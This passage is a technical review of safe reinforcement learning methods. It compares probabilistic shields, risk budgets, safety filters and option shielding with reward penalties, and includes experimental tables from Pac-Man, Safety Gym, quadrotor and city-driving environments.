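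The precision of a risk estimate also depends on the kind of interval used. One version uses Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a guarantee, but the interval narrows only with the square root of the number of trials. For 1,000 unknown transitions and an overall error rate of 10%, 10,000 safe trials leave an upper limit of about 2.2%, whereas a limit designed for events that have never occurred would be about 0.1%. The Hoeffding interval sometimes failed to become precise enough during training. The default interval narrows faster but has no such guarantee.

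The "crossroads" environment tests risks that appear late. The agent first chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one where it may slip into an unsafe state, then follows that road for 100 steps. In "gravity", the agent collects rewards near a gravity well that may drag it in. The table shows how often the final policy was unsafe, averaged over 100 training runs.

| Lookahead h | Crossroads: unsafe | Crossroads: reward | Gravity: unsafe | Gravity: reward |
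|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 47.1% | 24.61 |
| 25 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 21.5% | 22.16 |
| 75 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 6.9% | 13.55 |
| 100 | 0.0% | 5.12 | 4.0% | 8.27 |
| 200 | 0.0% | 5.12 | 1.5% | 1.24 |

At every tested horizon up to 75 steps, the crossroads agent took the dangerous road, as did an agent without a shield. Most of the danger probably lies near the end of the road, because if it were spread evenly, a 12-step lookahead would already give a risk of about 6%, above the limit. More experience would not help, because even an agent with perfect probabilities underestimates the risk when the horizon is too short.

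The agent without a shield chose the dangerous road despite a large penalty for violations. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the more frequent positive rewards outweighed the penalty during learning.

Not knowing the true probabilities also reduced the reward in the gravity environment. With a shield computed from the true probabilities, the agent got a reward of 19.86, and 4.5% of runs were unsafe. With the learned shield at h = 100, the agent was about as safe but got a reward of only 8.27. In the other three environments, the horizon made little difference to safety.

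The approaches differ mainly in what the designer must know beforehand:

| Approach | Known beforehand | Learned from experience | What the theory provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier function | a lower limit on ρ, to know when to stop | which actions have a minimal risk above zero | expected number of samples |
| Step-wise constraints | that a safe policy exists | unsafe states and possible transitions | total violation |
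| Bayesian risk | nearby unsafe states and a prior | transition probabilities | approximate confidence in the risk |
| Adaptive shielding | all unsafe states and possible transitions | transition probabilities | intervals with a guarantee, in one version |

### Making rare violations common in simulation

If the designer has a simulator with known probabilities, rare-event sampling can reduce the number of simulated runs needed to estimate the risk. Its best-known form, importance sampling, makes dangerous outcomes more likely in the simulation and gives each violation a smaller weight to compensate.

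Suppose a violation requires three independent faults, each with probability 0.01, so its probability is one in a million. Direct simulation needs about 384 million runs to estimate this to within 10%. If the simulator raises each fault's probability to 0.5, one run in eight ends in a violation, and each violation gets a weight of (0.01/0.5)³, or 0.000008. The estimate still averages one in a million, but about 2,700 runs are enough for the same accuracy.

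The weights are correct only if the assumed fault probabilities are correct. If each fault has a probability of 0.02 instead of 0.01, the estimate is too low by a factor of eight, however many runs the simulator makes. Estimating a fault probability of 0.01 to within 10% takes about 38,000 real trials, or 114,000 for all three faults. This is still far fewer than 384 million, because the agent never has to observe the complete accident. But this works only if the faults are independent. If icy weather causes all three at once, the true risk could be close to 0.01, and separate trials of each fault would not reveal it.

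## Penalising risky states compared with blocking risky actions

A designer who has a risk estimate for every action can subtract it from the reward or give it to a shield, which blocks actions whose risk exceeds a limit. In the ledge example, a shield with a limit of 0.05 keeps the agent off the ledge even on its first trip. An agent that is penalised only when it falls has to fall before it can learn to avoid the ledge.

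The shield's advantage depends on the accuracy of its model. If the engineer leaves the slip out of it, the shield will keep allowing the ledge however often the agent falls. A penalty at X would still eventually teach the agent to avoid it.

### How a probabilistic shield works

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, a paper they first posted in 2018, compare each action with the safest one available. They build the shield in five steps:

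1. They record how the other actors move, such as the ghosts in Pac-Man, and turn the counts into probabilities.
2. They build a Markov decision process that contains everyone's position but no rewards.
3. For each action a in state s, a model checker computes val(s, a), the minimal risk over the next ten steps if the agent takes a.
4. The program finds the lowest of these values, opt(s).
5. The shield allows a only if δ · val(s, a) ≤ opt(s), where δ is between 0 and 1.

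With δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing, with δ = 0.5 it allows actions up to twice as risky as the safest one, and with δ = 1 it allows only the safest actions. The shield always leaves at least one action available, whereas a fixed limit may block every action in a dangerous state.

Jansen and colleagues introduce δ as a limit on the increase in risk, but their formula limits the ratio of an action's risk to that of the safest action. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows a risk of 0.8 if the safest action has a risk of 0.4. If the safest action has no risk, the shield blocks every action with any risk, so it would block the ledge even if the agent slipped only once in a billion trips.

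The rule also doesn't limit the risk of a whole run, because each value assumes the safest behaviour afterwards. Suppose an agent can leave a corridor with a risk of 0.01, and this risk doubles with each step deeper. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows every step deeper, and after five steps the safest remaining action has a risk of 0.32. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can make a violation likely. A fixed limit on the maximal risk after each action would prevent this but might leave the agent with no permitted action.

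The horizon is short because the risk over unlimited time is often 1 and because errors in the learned model accumulate. A short horizon also keeps the computation manageable. Leaving out the rewards reduces the number of states in one Pac-Man maze from about 10⁵⁰ to 10¹², and the program then considers each ghost separately and ignores those too far away to matter. The computation for the largest maze still took about five and a half hours on one processor core.

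The table shows averages over 300 training episodes. Both agents lost 500 points when a ghost caught them, so even the agent without a shield was penalised, but only once it was caught.

| Maze | Ghosts | Score without shield | Score with shield | Wins without | Wins with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
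| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

With three or four ghosts, looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep the agent from being surrounded. In a simulated warehouse, shielding the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the success rate from 16% to 71%. These results show that a shield helps early in training, but a penalised agent has little time to catch up in 300 episodes. The experiments also did not include an agent penalised for the same ten-step risk.

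### Giving the agent a risk budget

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, limit the risk over the whole run. They add to the state a number q, called the safety level, which caps the probability of a violation. At each step the agent chooses a probability for each action and a new safety level for each possible next state. The average of the new levels, weighted by the probability of reaching each state, must not exceed q, and no state's level may be below its minimal risk.

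Suppose the agent starts at S with a budget of 0.05. L requires a budget of at least 0.1 and W requires none, so the agent can take the ledge at most half the time. The best permitted policy is therefore the coin toss, which earns 8.5. No fixed penalty reliably produces this policy.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that depends only on the state and the remaining budget stays within the limit, including the poor policies found early in training. If the minimal risks are exact, the best such policy is also the best of all policies that meet the limit. In practice, the program uses upper bounds on these risks, computed by interval iteration. The resulting loss of reward disappears as the bounds tighten, provided that some policy has a risk strictly below the limit. The guarantee only limits the probability of a violation, so with a limit of 0.05, one training run in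 twenty may still end in one.

They trained PPO, a standard learning algorithm, with this shield in six environments with limits between 0.001 and 0.05. The largest was a Pac-Man game with over 100,000 states, not counting the coins. The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training. In every environment it outperformed PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, which learned to respect the limit but had difficulty earning reward. PPO without the shield learned faster, especially on two bridge tasks where the direct route was dangerous.

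The comparison gives the shield an advantage, because the shield was given the transition probabilities that matter for safety, while the other methods had to learn about the danger from experience. The comparison also included no earlier shield, although Hamel-De le Court and colleagues argue that the one by Jansen and colleagues can violate safety in practice. When the probabilities are unknown, an engineer needs something like the adaptive shield of Brorholt and colleagues, which estimates them during training.

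*SC2* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2026) extended the budget to nested rules, in which one probability limit contains another. Its test rule requires that, with probability at least q, the agent never enters a state from which its chance of staying safe forever is below 0.6. An engineer might want a human to take over in such states. On the ledge, D is such a state but L is not, so an agent that always takes the ledge satisfies the rule for any q up to 0.9.

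The agent now keeps a separate probability for each part of the rule, and the guarantee again covers training. The experiments tested the method in four environments with q = 0.5 and q = 0.9 but included no other algorithm, so they show that it can learn under nested rules but not how it compares with a penalty.

### Teaching a shielded agent about the danger

A shield can prevent the agent from learning what is dangerous. Suppose the shield substitutes the road whenever the agent proposes the ledge, and the agent credits the reward to the action it proposed. Both choices then earn 8, so the agent does not learn to prefer the road and may take the ledge once the shield is removed.

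In *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2024) found a related problem in Safety Gym, where their shielded agent's returns varied widely. They suspect that the task policy kept steering through hazards while the shield kept braking.

Approximate model-based shielding learns a model from camera images. Before each action, the shield simulates 512 futures of 15 steps under the current policy, and a safety critic extends the lookahead to about 30 steps. If fewer than 99% of these futures are safe, a backup policy trained only to avoid violations chooses the action. The shield therefore limits the policy risk, whereas the previous shields use the minimal risk.

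The 99% threshold is meant to keep the true risk below 10%, with a margin for error. For a learned model, the theorem requires about 1,300 simulated futures for 99% confidence. By the same formula, 512 simulated futures give only about 75% confidence. The theorem also assumes that the model is almost exact in every state.

Goodall and Belardinelli tried three ways of telling the task policy about the danger. All of them change the policy gradient, the rule that makes actions with high returns more likely:

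- **The penalty critic (PENL)** subtracts a fixed multiple of the expected future cost from the return.
- **The probabilistic logic policy gradient (PLPG)** also multiplies the return by the ratio of two probabilities that the backup policy stays safe, one after the action and one before it. For the ledge this ratio is 0.9, and 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 is still more than 8, so only the cost penalty could make the agent prefer the road.
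- **Counter-example guided policy optimisation (COPT)** subtracts the same kind of penalty and reduces the weight of returns from simulated runs that contain a violation. With the published settings, a safe run keeps about 70% of its return and a run with one violation about half, so only runs with several violations lose nearly all of it.

The comparison agent had no shield but used an adaptive Lagrangian penalty and the same kind of learned model. The table gives averages over five training runs of one million frames, or 1.5 million for PointGoal2.

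| Method | PointGoal1: return | PointGoal1: violations | PointGoal2: return | PointGoal2: violations | CarGoal1: return | CarGoal1: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shield and PENL | 17.3 | 9,354 | 10.6 | 29,720 | 8.9 | 11,423 |
| Shield and PLPG | 17.8 | 13,937 | 10.3 | 30,673 | 5.9 | 13,236 |
| Shield and COPT | 18.2 | 10,766 | 9.2 | 30,839 | 6.0 | 14,500 |
| Lagrangian, no shield | 19.2 | 24,996 | 15.8 | 52,157 | 11.2 | 28,639 |

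The shielded agents had roughly 40% to 60% fewer violations but learned more slowly. After ten million frames on PointGoal1, PLPG and COPT had returns of 19.5 and 18.7, close to the Lagrangian agent's 19.7. PENL had only 16.6 and appeared to become unstable.

Goodall and Belardinelli did not include an agent with the same fixed penalty and no shield, so it is uncertain how much the shield itself contributed. They also did not test the trained policies with the shield switched off, which would have shown whether the policies had learned to be safe without it.

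### Penalising the size of a correction

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, did run that test. Their safety filter plans a short sequence of control inputs that ends in a region where a known controller can keep the system safe. It then changes the agent's proposed action as little as possible. During training the agent receives

r − α · ‖proposed action − corrected action‖²,

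where α sets the size of the penalty. The agent loses reward before any violation happens, and loses more the further its action was from a safe one. This is a distance between actions, so it doesn't show how likely a violation was.

The task was to fly a simulated quadrotor along a figure of eight that extended slightly beyond the permitted area, so perfect tracking would break the constraint. The filtered agents also started every episode from a state that the filter could keep safe. The maximum return was 250.

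| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps in violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| No filter, 0.1 per violation | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| Filter, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |
| Filter, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 0.22% |

With a small correction penalty, the agent learned to depend on the filter, and its return fell sharply when the filter was removed. With a larger penalty (α = 10), the agent performed as well without the filter as with it. But every agent still violated the constraints without the filter, though less often as α grew, so a good return did not show that an agent was safe.

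The filter's main benefit was far fewer violations during training. It improved final return by less than 2% over the best violation penalty, well within the spread of the results. Each training step took about five times as long with the filter. In flights with a real quadrotor, the filtered agent with α = 1 scored 316, compared with 312 for an agent trained with a violation penalty of 1 and 264 for one trained with no penalty. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also tried CPO and another safe learning method, but neither learned the task, so the comparison covers only fixed penalties for violations.

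### Shielding whole manoeuvres

A shield that checks only the next step needs little knowledge of the environment but misses dangers further ahead. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, extend the check to options, which are behaviours of several steps such as driving to the next crossing. The designer supplies the options and a set of logical rules that give the probability that a single step is safe. A critic then learns the probability of completing an option o safely from state s:

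P(safe | s, o) = E[ P(safe | s, a) · ( e(s′) + (1 − e(s′)) · P(safe | s′, o) ) ],

where e(s′) is the probability that the option ends at s′. The critic needs no discount factor because every option ends within a limited number of steps. Its target also doesn't depend on how the agent chooses between options, so data from earlier policies remain valid.

The shield multiplies the probability of choosing each option by that option's safety and rescales the results to add up to 1. This works well for options that are almost certainly unsafe but barely changes how often the agent takes small risks. An agent that would otherwise choose evenly between road and ledge would still take the ledge 47% of the time.

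Ascari and colleagues tested the method in a simulated city. On the larger map, pedestrians blocked the shortest route in half the episodes, and the safe route was a long detour. The five baselines were PPO with single steps, PPO with a one-step shield, and PPO with options in three versions: unmodified, with a penalty in the reward, and with a Lagrangian penalty. Each result is an average over ten training runs.

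With a critic learned during training, the option shield had 87% fewer cumulative violations than unmodified PPO with options and 83% fewer than the Lagrangian version, the only two baselines that consistently reached the goal. The agents with a reward penalty or a one-step shield also had few violations, but they never learned the task. A critic trained beforehand reduced violations to nearly zero, but training it requires a separate phase of data collection.

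The smaller map allows a better comparison with penalties because every method learned to reach the goal on it. At each step, the agent had a 30% chance of being forced to repeat its previous move. The table shows how much the option shield reduced violations compared with three of the baselines.

| Compared with | Critic learned during training | Critic trained beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the reward | 79% | 99% |
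| Lagrangian penalty | 80% | 99% |
| One-step shield | 75% | 98% |

Ascari and colleagues' results are good evidence for blocking risky actions when the designer can supply suitable options and correct safety rules. However, the experiments used two maps of one simulator with perfect sensors, and did not include another shield with a long lookahead.

### Separate controllers for safety and performance

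*Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (Lin, Moothedath and Borkar, 2026) divides each action between two controllers that learn together. The emergency controller tries to keep the system in the safe set for as long as possible, assuming the regular controller makes the worst choice. It maximises the logarithm of g, the rate Jang and colleagues use to measure how fast safety decays. The regular controller minimises the average running cost and learns more slowly, so it can treat the emergency controller as nearly fixed.

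The regular controller is not penalised for risk. It learns from adjusted transition probabilities that describe only runs that stay safe forever. In the patrol example, the adjustment removes the robot's 0.1 chance of falling from the edge, and raises its chance of returning to the corridor to 0.59 and its chance of staying to 0.41. RESPO, by contrast, uses one policy for both jobs.

Lin and colleagues prove that the emergency controller's learning converges. If some emergency action always keeps the next state safe, whatever the regular controller does, the final policy never leaves the safe set. They state that this guarantee does not cover exploration or a policy after limited training. The proof also requires the agent to keep trying every combination of actions, including dangerous ones, in every safe state, so the method suits a simulator better than a robot that must not fall while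 it learns. The algorithm stores its values in tables, and Lin and colleagues tested it in a grid world and a car task with a fixed layout.

### Choosing between a shield and a penalty

A shield with a risk budget gives the strongest guarantee when the safety model is reliable and the limit applies during training. A penalty is more suitable when no such model exists, or when a large reward should justify a small risk. If the agent must work without its shield after training, the quadrotor results support training with a substantial correction penalty and then testing safety separately with the shield off.

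The evidence doesn't yet show that blocking is better than penalising when both use the same information. The shields in Jansen et al. and Hamel-De le Court et al. used a model of the danger, which the penalised agents didn't have. A fairer experiment would give both agents the same risk value for each action, penalise one for taking risky actions and block the other from taking them, then compare their violations during training and after the shield is removed.
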